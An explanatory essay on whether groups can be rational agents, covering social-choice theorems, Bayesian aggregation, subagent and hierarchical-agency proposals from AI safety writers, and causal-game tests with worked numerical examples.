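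Moen uses the example of a political party to show what the fiction of group agency can hide. All three members believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but two of them vote that they do not, because they don't want the party to support cutting emissions. The party then adopts a belief that none of its members holds. An observer who treats the party as one agent would have to think it had overlooked overwhelming evidence, and would miss the strategic voting that is visible when looking at the members. Individuals may also deny inconvenient facts, but Moen holds that they do not contain smaller agents with their own strategies. Moen objects to comparing group members to neurons for the same reason.

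This is persuasive for small groups whose members know what is at stake and how the others are likely to vote. It is less convincing as a general explanation, because Moen tends to infer the members' preferences from their votes. If the court finds the defendant liable, Moen takes Baker and Clark to have cared more about the premises. But they may have voted honestly on each question because that is a judge's job. In the example of the party, an observer could instead treat its denial of global warming as something it says for advantage, and then predict quite accurately that it will oppose the next emissions bill.

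Moen examines the answer to strategic voting that List and Pettit give in their book. They look for procedures under which honesty is in every member's interest. Such a procedure must settle each proposition by the votes on it alone, and extra support must never count against a proposition. These procedures are feasible if the propositions that members care about are logically independent, but often they are not. The alternative is for members to care more about good reasons and less about getting their way, perhaps because they want the esteem of colleagues who value honesty. List and Pettit admit that this is hard.

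Moen replies that their theory then describes idealized groups, although they wanted it to work for "real people, who behave strategically when this is expedient." This is a serious problem for groups in which a lot depends on the outcome, but it matters much less when members have little to gain by lying.

### The accounting board

Alexander and Morley studied how decisions are made at the International Accounting Standards Board, whose rules more than a hundred countries adopted. They used interviews, held between 2009 and 2016, with 21 people who worked for the board or dealt with it. They found that the board or its predecessor had violated each of the four conditions, and that they could explain every violation by looking at the individuals involved.

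The board did not meet the condition of universal domain because two men had picked all fourteen of its original members, who were "by and large of like mind." The members later split into two camps over whether companies should report their assets at current market values. Such a split need not bring back the discursive dilemma, because if each camp votes as a bloc, the larger one wins every vote and the board's judgments are as consistent as that camp's.

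The board also fell short of collective rationality. It withdrew a proposed standard whose definition of a liability conflicted with the board's own conceptual framework, but one of its published standards used a very similar definition. Members had unequal influence. Some dominated discussions through force of personality, and native English speakers had an advantage. Some members also wrote text for the technical staff, who were supposed to draft the proposals independently.

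The board's predecessor provides the example for systematicity. In 1995 it had three years to produce a set of core standards, including one on financial instruments, or it would lose its authority. To save time on that standard, it copied much of an American one almost word for word and approved it with little discussion of the details. Its approval therefore did not reflect what the members thought of the standard's individual parts. But it is easy to see why people who wanted their organization to survive voted for it.

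Alexander and Morley also deny that groups in general *ought* to meet the conditions other than collective rationality. For example, a company's directors have good reason to give the finance director's opinion extra weight on financial questions. And people who compromise let what they accept on one issue depend on what they get on another.

These violations do not count against the theorem, which implies that every group must violate at least one condition. Giving up systematicity is also consistent with List and Pettit's view, since they think this is how individuals come to form a group agent. But the case undermines the inference that a group that gives up systematicity is irreducible. A single board shows that this inference can fail, though not how often it does. Alexander and Morley accept that irreducible group agents are possible, but they think that those who believe in them now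 have to show that some real groups are irreducible agents.

In their book, List and Pettit expect disagreement to be common even on an expert panel whose members have no conflicts of interest, so a group cannot rely on its members' agreement to keep its judgments consistent. They acknowledge that some bodies, such as the UN Security Council, often avoid forming a judgment, but argue that a group agent must generally be able to form one.

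Pettit has also argued, with the philosopher Frank Jackson, that explanations at different levels can complement each other, and that which one to prefer depends on one's purpose. Suppose a company has to decide whether to settle a case before it reaches Adams, Baker and Clark. If its lawyers know the judges well, they should try to predict each judge's vote. If they know only the court's past rulings and its habit of voting on the premises, they may do better to treat the court as a single agent that tries to stay consistent with its record.

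## How members' goals become a group's goal

A group needs goals as well as judgments, and majority voting can make its goals inconsistent too. Suppose three partners in a firm rank three uses for this year's profit.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dana** | warehouse | laboratory | dividend |
| **Eli** | laboratory | dividend | warehouse |
| **Fay** | dividend | warehouse | laboratory |

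Dana and Fay prefer the warehouse to the laboratory, Dana and Eli prefer the laboratory to the dividend, and Eli and Fay prefer the dividend to the warehouse. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no option is the firm's favorite. If the partners vote on two options and then vote between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes chooses the outcome. An outsider could also take money from the firm. If it were planning a warehouse, it would pay a small fee to switch to the dividend, another to switch to the laboratory, and a third to return to the warehouse.

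The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox in 1785. Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes well beyond majority voting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains. Arrow looked for a rule that turns any combination of members' rankings into a group ranking without cycles. Under this rule, the group should prefer one option to another whenever all members do. No single member should always get their way, and the group's ranking of any two options should depend only on how members rank those two. No rule meets all these conditions when there are at least three options.

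The last condition resembles List and Pettit's systematicity, because it also makes the group settle each question by the members' views on that question alone. But Arrow's rules use very little information, and they ignore how strong each member's preferences are. The table would look the same if Fay would be ruined without the dividend and the other two barely cared. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people.

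### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi got a more positive result in 1955 by considering how people choose between gambles. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) illustrates this approach with an example about fruit. Suppose Ann likes bananas most and coconuts least, so we set her utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, her utility for an apple is 0.7. An agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways will rank all gambles by their *expected utility*, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

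Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members and the group all maximize expected utility using the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are. It follows that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

The proof is short for two people. Ann's utility for an apple is *a*. Bob also likes bananas most and coconuts least, and his utility for a strawberry is *s*. On the group's scale, bananas for both are worth 1 and coconuts for both are worth 0. We need to find the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

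In one coin toss, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. Both tosses give Ann an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is therefore indifferent between the tosses, so the group must be too. Since coconuts for both are worth 0, the value of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry must equal the value of giving only Ann her apple plus the value of giving only Bob his strawberry.

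Let *w* be the group's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a chance *a* of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so an apple for Ann alone is worth *a* × *w* to the group. Likewise, if *v* is the group's utility when Bob gets the banana and Ann the coconut, a strawberry for Bob alone is worth *s* × *v*. The group's utility when Ann gets an apple and Bob a strawberry is *aw* + *sv*, a sum of *a* and *s* weighted by *w* and *v*.

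The proof does not determine *w*. It depends on how much the group values a banana for Ann when Bob gets a coconut, which cannot be worked out from what Ann and Bob would choose for themselves. If the group only has to be indifferent between two options when all its members are, a weight can be zero or negative. Requiring the group to prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody makes every weight positive, but does not determine its size. Equal weights are not neutral either, because the unit of each person's utility scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves every group decision the same. In practice, the weights may reflect who has more bargaining power.

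Suppose Ann and Bob own a café and are choosing between three plans. The first two columns give their utilities, and the other columns give the weighted sums for three pairs of weights.

| Plan | Ann | Bob | Ann 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Ann 0.6, Bob 0.4 | Ann 0.2, Bob 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Late-night bar** | 10 | 2 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 3.6 |
| **Lunch menu** | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| **Bakery** | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 8.4 |

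The café adds a lunch menu if the weights are equal, and becomes a bar if they are 0.6 and 0.4. Both are consistent goals, and an observer who knew all of Ann's and Bob's preferences would still need the weights to predict what the café will do.

Some critics reject Harsanyi's assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention the economist Peter Diamond, who denied that a group should have to rank gambles by expected utility. Many people would think it fairer to toss a coin for an indivisible prize than to hand it to one of two people. But if the prize is worth the same to the group whichever of them gets it, a group that maximizes expected utility has no reason to prefer the coin toss.

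### When members disagree about the facts

The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) discusses an example in which they don't. Two gentlemen have to decide whether to fight a duel, and each is 85% sure that he would win. Both value winning at 1 and not fighting at 0. The first values losing at −5, because he is afraid of dying, and the second values it at 0. The duel has an expected utility of 0.10 for the first and 0.85 for the second, so both want to fight.

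Suppose a group agent averages the two gentlemen's utilities and probabilities. It values a win for the first gentleman at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2, and it considers the two equally likely. The duel then has an expected utility of −0.75, so the group refuses to do what both its members want. With these utilities, it would agree to fight only if it were more than 80% sure that the first gentleman would win, which would require giving his probabilities about 93% of the weight.

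Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) proved in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* that no choice of averages solves this problem in general. They assumed that the group forms its beliefs from its members' beliefs alone and its values from its members' values alone, that it adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto optimal. The only procedures that meet these conditions take the group's beliefs from one member alone.

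Philippe Mongin reached similar conclusions by working directly with members' preferences between uncertain prospects. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, he imagines an insurer who consults a panel of experts about which policy to sell. The insurer wants to be as rational as the experts and to follow them whenever they are unanimous. Under some technical assumptions, weaker versions of the unanimity requirement make one expert a dictator, and the strongest version leads to a contradiction unless the experts share either their probabilities or their utilities. The paradox disappears if the value of an outcome can depend in any way on the state of the world, as money may be worth less to someone who has died. But this solution has a serious drawback, because we can then no longer infer people's probabilities from their choices.

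A group might instead stop deferring to its members when they agree for conflicting reasons. Mongin calls such agreement spurious. In Dietrich's example, all the citizens of a state want it to leave a union. Some want openness to the wider world, others want isolation, and each side thinks independence would bring what it wants. The gentlemen's agreement to fight is spurious in the same way, since they cannot both be 85% likely to win.

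Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed that a group can consistently average both its members' utilities and their probabilities if it follows unanimous preferences only where members agree on the relevant probabilities. Dietrich objects that such a group does not learn as a rational agent would.

| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
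| **First gentleman** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Second gentleman** | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| **Average** | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

They then learn that the second gentleman does not have a better weapon. A single agent with the average beliefs would now be 83% sure that the first gentleman is stronger, and the duel would be worth 0.08 to the group. But the gentlemen update to 94% and 50%, which average to 72%, and at 72% the duel is worth −0.19. Someone who treated the pair as one rational agent would therefore wrongly predict that the pair changes its mind after the news.

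Dietrich's solution is to average the utilities as before but combine the probabilities geometrically. With two members, this means multiplying their probabilities for each possibility, taking the square root, and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. The group then reaches the same probability, about 80%, whether it combines its members' probabilities before or after the news, and it very slightly favors fighting. Dietrich proves that only rules of this kind let a group update rationally when there are three or more possible states of the world. This result requires that the group's preferences vary smoothly with its members' and follow their unanimous preferences at least when they agree on all probabilities. A group can therefore be fully rational even though its members disagree about the facts, but it must sometimes overrule them all, as this one does when it refuses the duel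 before the news arrives.

### Weights that follow successful predictions

Ann and Bob may not want a group agent that overrules them both. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what two people should want from a jointly owned machine that will act for them over time. Critch still requires Pareto optimality but drops fixed weights.

In Critch's example, a robot will divide a cake between two people, here called Ann and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30, and none at 0. Ann is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives Ann the whole cake when it sees red and Bob the whole cake when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, but no robot with fixed weights will follow it. If Ann's weight is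 between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake. Outside that range, it gives one person the whole cake whatever color it sees.

Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy must evaluate each person's utility using that person's own beliefs, and multiply each person's weight by the probability they gave to what the machine has observed. Suppose Ann and Bob start with equal weights at the café, and Ann gives the mayor a 0.9 chance of re-election while Bob gives 0.6. If the mayor wins, their weights become proportional to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Dividing both by their total, 0.75, gives new weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If the mayor loses, the weights are proportional to 0.05 and 0.20, so the new weights are 0.2 and 0.8.

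According to the earlier table, the café then becomes a bar if the mayor wins and a bakery if the mayor loses, even though the election doesn't affect how much either owner likes these plans. In effect, Ann and Bob have bet influence over the café on the election. If five such independent predictions in a row went Ann's way, her weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.88.

If the owners have the same beliefs, the weights never change, and Critch's result reduces to Harsanyi's. Critch's result also avoids Hylland and Zeckhauser's impossibility result, because the machine never merges beliefs and values separately. One can still describe the machine as a single agent, though an odd one. It acts as if a hidden coin flip had decided at the start whose beliefs and goals are both correct, Ann's or Bob's, and as if it were learning the result from experience. An observer who assumed the machine's goals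 were constant would fail to predict its behavior, but one who knew the starting weights and both owners' beliefs could predict it exactly.

Critch lists several reasons why the theorem is not yet a practical method for cooperation. Serving Ann alone is also Pareto optimal, so the theorem doesn't ensure that Bob gains anything by taking part. By his own beliefs, the café policy is worth only 5.2 to Bob (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10), so he would refuse it if he could insist on the lunch menu, which is worth 6 to him. The theorem also assumes that Ann and Bob know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from each other. If Bob has seen evidence that Ann hasn't, she should want to learn from him before betting against him. Both also have reasons to lie, for example by exaggerating how well they would do without an agreement.

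A member whose predictions keep failing ends up with hardly any influence, and so has little reason to stay. A machine may carry out the agreement anyway, but a partnership or an alliance of countries would have to keep members who regret joining.

### Acting only when nobody objects

A group can also combine its members' goals without weighting them, by giving every member a veto. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, a forum post about AI safety, describes a pizza committee in which one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. The committee will trade a pizza with either topping for one with both, but it won't trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one or the reverse, because one member would veto the trade.

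Such a group has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. This committee keeps whichever topping it has, whereas an indifferent agent would swap back and forth if swapping were free. The committee's final topping therefore depends on which one it started with. No single utility function describes this behavior, but nobody can charge the committee fees for a series of trades that returns it to its original topping, as they could with Dana, Eli and Fay.

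Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles, as long as the number of options is finite. Each committee member is a *subagent*, an agent within a larger one. The pizza example needs two, and more complicated preferences may need more. The committee model would apply to individual people as well as groups, since people's choices often depend on how they reached their current situation. It would also apply to markets, which respond differently to the same prices depending on which traders hold the wealth.

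Four years later, Wentworth withdrew part of the argument. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that members with vetoes can do better by giving up some of their vetoes. In its example, the two authors, John and David, assign these utilities to three pizzas.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| **David** | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| **John** | 2 | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John would refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy, and David would refuse to trade anchovy for pepperoni. They can sign a contract in which each gives up his veto. John then loses 1 when they move from mushroom to anchovy and gains 2 when they move on to pepperoni. David gains 2 and then loses 1, so each ends up ahead by 1.

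If one of the two offers comes more often than the other, the contract could leave one party worse off. The parties can solve this by making each promise take effect only with a certain probability, chosen so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The only change is then that they sometimes get pepperoni instead of mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that groups with incomplete preferences have an incentive to keep signing such contracts until a single utility function describes them.

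If this is right, veto groups tend to become more unified over time, at least if their members can make binding promises. The argument is still informal, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several gaps. They assume both people expect the same offers, although different expectations might also allow bets like those in Critch's cake example. They also assume that the two think ahead when signing the contract but not when trading. They recognize that most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. If those economists are right, Wentworth and Lorell's argument implies that someone should be able to make money by arranging the missing contracts.

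Other critics object that incomplete preferences can arise without vetoes. A single agent might fail to rank two options because it lacks information or time to think. If it follows a suitable rule for choosing, it need not predictably do worse by its own standards. This objection is stronger for individual minds than for committees, whose members hold vetoes and can bargain over them.

### Toward a theory of agents made of agents

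All these results assume that the members are agents and address whether the group is one too. In *Hierarchical Agency*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit calls for a theory that applies at once to every level, such as a company, its departments and the people in them. Kulveit sets three requirements. The theory should use the same kind of mathematical object for the whole and its parts. These objects should represent goals and beliefs, not only actions. The theory should also be expressive enough to describe real situations, such as a company that gains agency at its employees' expense or wants them to be more loyal.

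In *Hierarchical Agency*, written as a conversation with the AI model Claude, Kulveit compares the current situation to the time before game theory, when generals and gamblers knew a good deal about conflict but had no common mathematics for it. He hopes a theory could eventually express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts, but the paper does not contain such a theory.

A reviewer who doubted the importance of the hierarchical approach proposed a toy model of when several agents have a collective intention. In the model, a choice is intentional if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the uniquely best one. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each player's toss can be intentional, because a player who expects the other to outguess any definite choice does best by tossing. The pair's joint choice cannot be intentional,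 because two tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, and whatever the pair wanted, it could do at least as well by picking the best of the four directly. In this example, both members are agents but the group is not. The reviewer called the model extremely simplistic, and it does not cover how a group comes to have an intention.

In a related proposal, *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo treats an agent's goals as subagents that look after their own interests and bargain over how the agent develops. One of his models is the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since. Ngo questions his own assumptions, noting that parts of an AI system may not understand their situation well enough to bargain, and that training may change the system's goals regardless of any bargain they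 strike. He also says it is unclear what would make an agreement binding without outside enforcement, especially if a later and wiser version of the agent thinks the agreement was a mistake. Ngo called the idea "speculative and vague," and one commenter complained that it doesn't explain what a goal is.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) formalize part of this program in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and define an outcome's utility to the agent as the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it, so the agent favors the outcomes it considers likely. To form a group, they combine the members' distributions geometrically, as Dietrich does with beliefs. The result is another distribution and therefore another agent, so the theory meets Kulveit's first requirement.

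They then ask when the group's distribution is better for every member than that member's own distribution, as measured by the member's own utility function. For example, two agents might both strongly favor outcome A but differ over B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent** | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| **Second agent** | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| **Geometric combination** | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
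| **Ordinary average** | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

On its own, each agent has an expected utility of −0.375. The geometric combination raises this to −0.360, because the group concentrates on the outcome that both favor. The ordinary average lowers it to −0.417. Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never make some members better off without making others worse off.

They also prove that geometric combination cannot benefit both agents when the agents disagree and there are only two outcomes. The group's probability for outcome A lies between the two agents' probabilities. The agent that gives A the higher probability therefore gains only if it favors the other outcome, B, and the agent that gives A the lower probability gains only if it favors A. Both conditions cannot hold, because an agent that favors A gives it a higher probability than one that favors B. With three or more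 outcomes, some groups benefit every member, but for some sets of agents, no choice of weights achieves this. A member's gain also does not guarantee a gain for that member's subagents.

These results are proven, but they cover much less than Kulveit asked for. They describe how distributions combine at a single moment and leave out strategy, bargaining and lying. They also assume that what an agent expects is the same as what it wants. That assumption fits a language model that learns by assigning high probability to text, and it follows a school of neuroscience that explains action as making one's predictions come true. It fits Ann and Bob less well, because Ann can be 90% sure that the mayor will be re-elected and still hope the mayor loses. Critch's bet works only because the machine keeps track of both beliefs and wishes.

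## Testing whether a single goal predicts what a group does

The theorems on combining goals start from what each member wants, but an observer often sees only what the group does. Jørgensen and colleagues have devised a formal test for this situation. The observer builds one model with all the group's members and another that replaces them with a single decision-maker, then makes corresponding changes to both and checks whether their predictions still match.

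Both models are *causal games*, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues introduced in *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023). A causal game is a diagram of variables, with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are the players' decisions, some are their utilities, and the rest are events that nobody chooses. In the *mechanized* version, each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines how it depends on its causes. A decision's mechanism is the player's policy. Mechanisms can depend on one another, since a player's best policy may depend on the payoffs and on the other players' policies.

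### Recognizing a single agent

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used such diagrams to detect individual agents. In their example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30.

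Suppose an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and repeats the game until the mouse has had time to learn this. A mouse that wants cheese will now head left. Kenton and colleagues roughly define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

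This definition excludes some things that seem to pursue goals. A thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep turning the heater on in a cold room even if the heater started cooling the room. The thermostat and its designers together are an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently if the heater worked that way. Likewise, a program that learns by trial and error usually stops being an agent once its developers freeze its policy, though the training process as a whole is an agent.

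Jørgensen and colleagues similarly define a decision as an agent with respect to a utility function if it responds rationally to that function however one sets the other mechanisms in the model. They mostly take "rationally" to mean that the policy is a best response to those settings. With a utility of 1 for cheese and 0 for no cheese, the mouse qualifies if it always heads whichever way gives it the better chance of getting the cheese. If the ice made it slip more than half the time, it would have to head away from the square where the cheese probably is.

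### Goals that predict nothing

A constant utility function, which gives every outcome the same value, fits whatever the mouse or the rock does, so the rock would also be an agent under this definition alone. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, a condition that excludes the rock.

However, it doesn't exclude every empty goal. A wooden door in a damp climate may swell over the years until it no longer opens when someone pushes it, so its response to a push depends on the climate. If the door's utility is constant, opening and staying shut are both best responses, and the door could count as a non-trivial agent. An observer therefore also needs to check that the proposed goal rules out some behavior.

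*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing does. For example, suppose a mouse can move toward the cheese or away from it, and moves toward it 80% of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each move a probability of 0.5, so the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse wants cheese but makes mistakes can give the right move 0.8 and the wrong one 0.2, which raises the average to −0.50. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. A utility function that values every outcome equally always scores 0, because it gives no reason to expect one move more than another.

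The measure also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to four, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. Many policies reach a large target, so reaching it is weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for it. Similarly, a company's survival during a boom is little evidence that survival is its goal.

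MacDermott and colleagues' measure comes in degrees, whereas Kenton and colleagues' method only sorts systems into agents and non-agents. But MacDermott and colleagues score behavior in the circumstances that a system normally encounters, so their measure may attribute a goal to the system that stops predicting its behavior once those circumstances change. Kenton and colleagues deliberately change the circumstances, as do Jørgensen and colleagues, who also measure the size of the prediction errors in their simulation.

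### Matching the group to a single agent

To get from individuals to groups, they use *causal abstraction*, an idea that Beckers and Halpern (2018) developed in *Abstracting Causal Models*. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if it gives the same answers about what interventions would do. Comparing the models requires two translations. One, τ, summarizes the members' actions and their results as actions and results of the group. The other, ω, turns a change to the members' circumstances or policies into a change to the single agent's. The condition is

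*P*(τ(*V*); *y*) = *P*′(*V*′; ω(*y*))

On the left, we make a change *y* to the members, let them settle into an equilibrium, and summarize the outcome *V*. On the right, we translate the change, apply it to the single-agent model, and read off its outcome *V*′. The two sides must give the same probabilities for every change we consider, including no change. If there are several equilibria, the two sides must give the same set of possibilities.

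Modeling the two people carrying a table as one agent that wants the largest total payoff fails this test. With the payoffs from the stairs example, best-response reasoning leads both carriers to slack, while the single agent would lift with both bodies. Suppose the table's owner fines each carrier 2 for slacking. Slacking then yields 2 if the other lifts, less than the 3 from lifting, and −1 if the other slacks, less than the 0 from lifting. Both carriers therefore lift, as the single agent would. The single-agent model predicts their behavior correctly only with the fine, so it is not an abstraction of the pair.

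A group whose members share a goal can still fail this test. Jørgensen and colleagues consider a version of Hi-Lo in which two players share one utility function, which is worth 2 if both choose option 1, 1 if both choose option 0, and 0 if they differ. A single agent controlling both choices would always choose option 1 for both, but two players who each choose the best response to the other may also settle on option 0. The single-agent and two-player models allow different outcomes, so the pair is not one agent. Kenton and colleagues get the opposite result in a similar case. Their method assigns all the decisions of a human and a robot with a shared utility function to one agent, which they consider a mistake to fix in future work.

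The Hi-Lo players do pass the test if they use what Jørgensen and colleagues call *first mover rationality*, where each player chooses on the assumption that the other will adapt to that choice. Both then choose option 1, as they would with team reasoning, although each player is predicting the other instead of asking what "we" should do. If the two matching outcomes were equally good, the players could still aim for different ones, so they would also need a common way to break ties.

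### An actor and a critic

Collective agency can also arise when no member has the group's goal. *Actor-critic* systems are programs that learn by trial and error. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor chooses an action. In Kenton and colleagues' model, the actor's utility is the critic's score for the chosen action, and the critic's utility falls with the square of its prediction error. Neither part is maximizing the reward, because the critic does just as well by correctly predicting a low reward as a high one, and the actor follows the critic's scores even when they are wrong.

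Suppose such a system steers a delivery robot that can take the main road or a side road. The main road is clear 80% of the time and the side road 30%. The robot earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 on a clear road and 0.1 on a blocked one. An accurate critic scores the main road at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the side road at 0.34, so the actor takes the main road. If the operator swaps the two reward probabilities, perhaps because the robot's job is now to find blockages, the scores become 0.26 and 0.66 and the actor switches to the side road. If the operator swaps them but keeps the critic's scores at their old values, the actor stays on the main road, so responding to the reward takes both the actor and the critic.

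Jørgensen and colleagues remove the critic from the diagram and leave one decision-maker whose utility is the reward. They prove that this simpler model always gives the same action as the original, whatever the probabilities are. The simpler model is a *strong* abstraction, meaning that every possible change to it corresponds to some change in the detailed one.

According to Kenton and colleagues, Christiano questioned diagrams of this kind in 2019 because one apparently reasonable diagram of an actor-critic system implied that the system was not trying to influence its surroundings or its reward. That diagram treated only the critic as an agent. Kenton and colleagues replied that the actor is an agent too, and suggested that a coarser diagram with a single agent would show the missing incentive. They did not explain why the coarser diagram was legitimate, but the proof does. Someone who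 analyzed the robot's two parts separately could miss that the whole system has a reason to block or clear roads if it can.

The proof relies on the critic scoring both roads accurately, including the one the robot doesn't take. But the critic's utility function only penalizes errors about the chosen road. Under the original rewards, a critic that had seen only the side road might score it correctly at 0.34 and the main road at 0. The actor would then stay on the side road, and neither the actor nor the critic could do better by its own standard if it alone changed. A real actor-critic system therefore resembles a single reward maximizer only if it explores enough to correct such errors.

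### Groups that cannot adapt

Knowing in advance that a group *cannot* become an agent would be useful for AI safety. Jørgensen and colleagues prove a first result of this kind. If each member follows a fixed policy whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and the summary of the group's observations keeps all the detail in the members' observations, then no strong abstraction can replace those members with a non-trivial agent.

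The proof uses the fact that any change to the single agent's circumstances corresponds to some change in the members' circumstances. The members' policies stay the same by assumption, so the group's policy does too, whereas a non-trivial agent would have to change its policy at least once.

The condition about detail is necessary because a careless summary can make fixed behavior look flexible. For example, a row of automatic doors might open for adults but not for children. An observer who records only that "a person approached" will find that the doors open almost every time on school days and about half the time in the holidays. The doors seem to follow a different rule in the holidays because the record doesn't show that more of the visitors are children.

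It is harder to say when this result covers AI agents. A language model's weights usually stay fixed while it works, but an agent built on it can change its plans when it reads that circumstances have changed. The result may apply if we treat that news as something the agent observes, because its policy is then fixed, but not if we treat the news as part of what sets the policy. MacDermott and colleagues made a similar objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, pointing out that one can write the same causal model with or without separate mechanisms and get different answers about whether it contains an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues' test also builds on mechanisms, so the objection seems to affect it too.

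### Five countries that pollute

To measure degrees of collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 99 to 412 citizens each and 1,000 in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. If a country emits *q* and the world emits *Q*, a citizen's utility is *aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*². Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution, though each extra unit helps less than the last, and suffer from the world's total. The numbers *a*, *b* and *d* differ from citizen to citizen.

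The detailed model contains every citizen. The simple model treats each country as one agent with the utility function *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*². Its equilibrium is easy to calculate. Take two countries that both have *A* = 10, *B* = 1 and *D* = 1. When a country pollutes slightly more, its utility changes at the rate 10 − 2*q* − 2*Q*. This rate is zero at the country's best choice, so *q* = 5 − *Q*. Adding the equations for both countries gives *Q* = 10 − 2*Q*, so total pollution is 10/3 and each country emits 5/3. For any number of countries, the formula is

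*Q* = ½ Σ(*A*/*B*) ÷ (1 + Σ(*D*/*B*))

which gives ½ × 20 ÷ 3 = 10/3 here.

The model also predicts how countries react to each other. Suppose a tax lowers the first country's *A* from 10 to 7. Total pollution falls to 2.83, with the first country emitting 0.67 and the second 2.17. The second country emitted only 1.67 before the tax, and nothing about its citizens has changed. Its increase offsets half of the first country's reduction. If the two countries were one agent that maximized their combined utility, they would have emitted only 2 in total before the tax, so total pollution can also indicate whether the countries act as one agent or two.

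In the simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues lowered citizens' values of *a* by varying amounts, as taxes or advocacy might, and calculated how much each country would then emit. They used 1,000 such changes to train a neural network to serve as ω. Given the changes to all the citizens, the network produced a value of *A*/*B* for each country, and the equilibrium formula turned these values into predictions of emissions. They tested the predictions on 500 new changes. As a baseline, they predicted that every country's emissions would stay the same.

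| Voting rule | Baseline error | Error with countries as agents | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Vickrey-Clarke-Groves** | 1.254 | 0.062 | −95.0% |
| **Median** | 1.248 | 0.142 | −88.6% |
| **Random dictator** | 4.645 | 5.077 | +9.3% |

The errors are averages over the tests, summed across the five countries.

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their utility functions, and payments between them make honest reporting each citizen's best strategy. The country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes the sum of its citizens' utilities. The simple model gives the country a utility function of the same form, so the model is exactly right here by construction, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. This part of the simulation checks that the method works, but it could not have shown that such countries are not agents.

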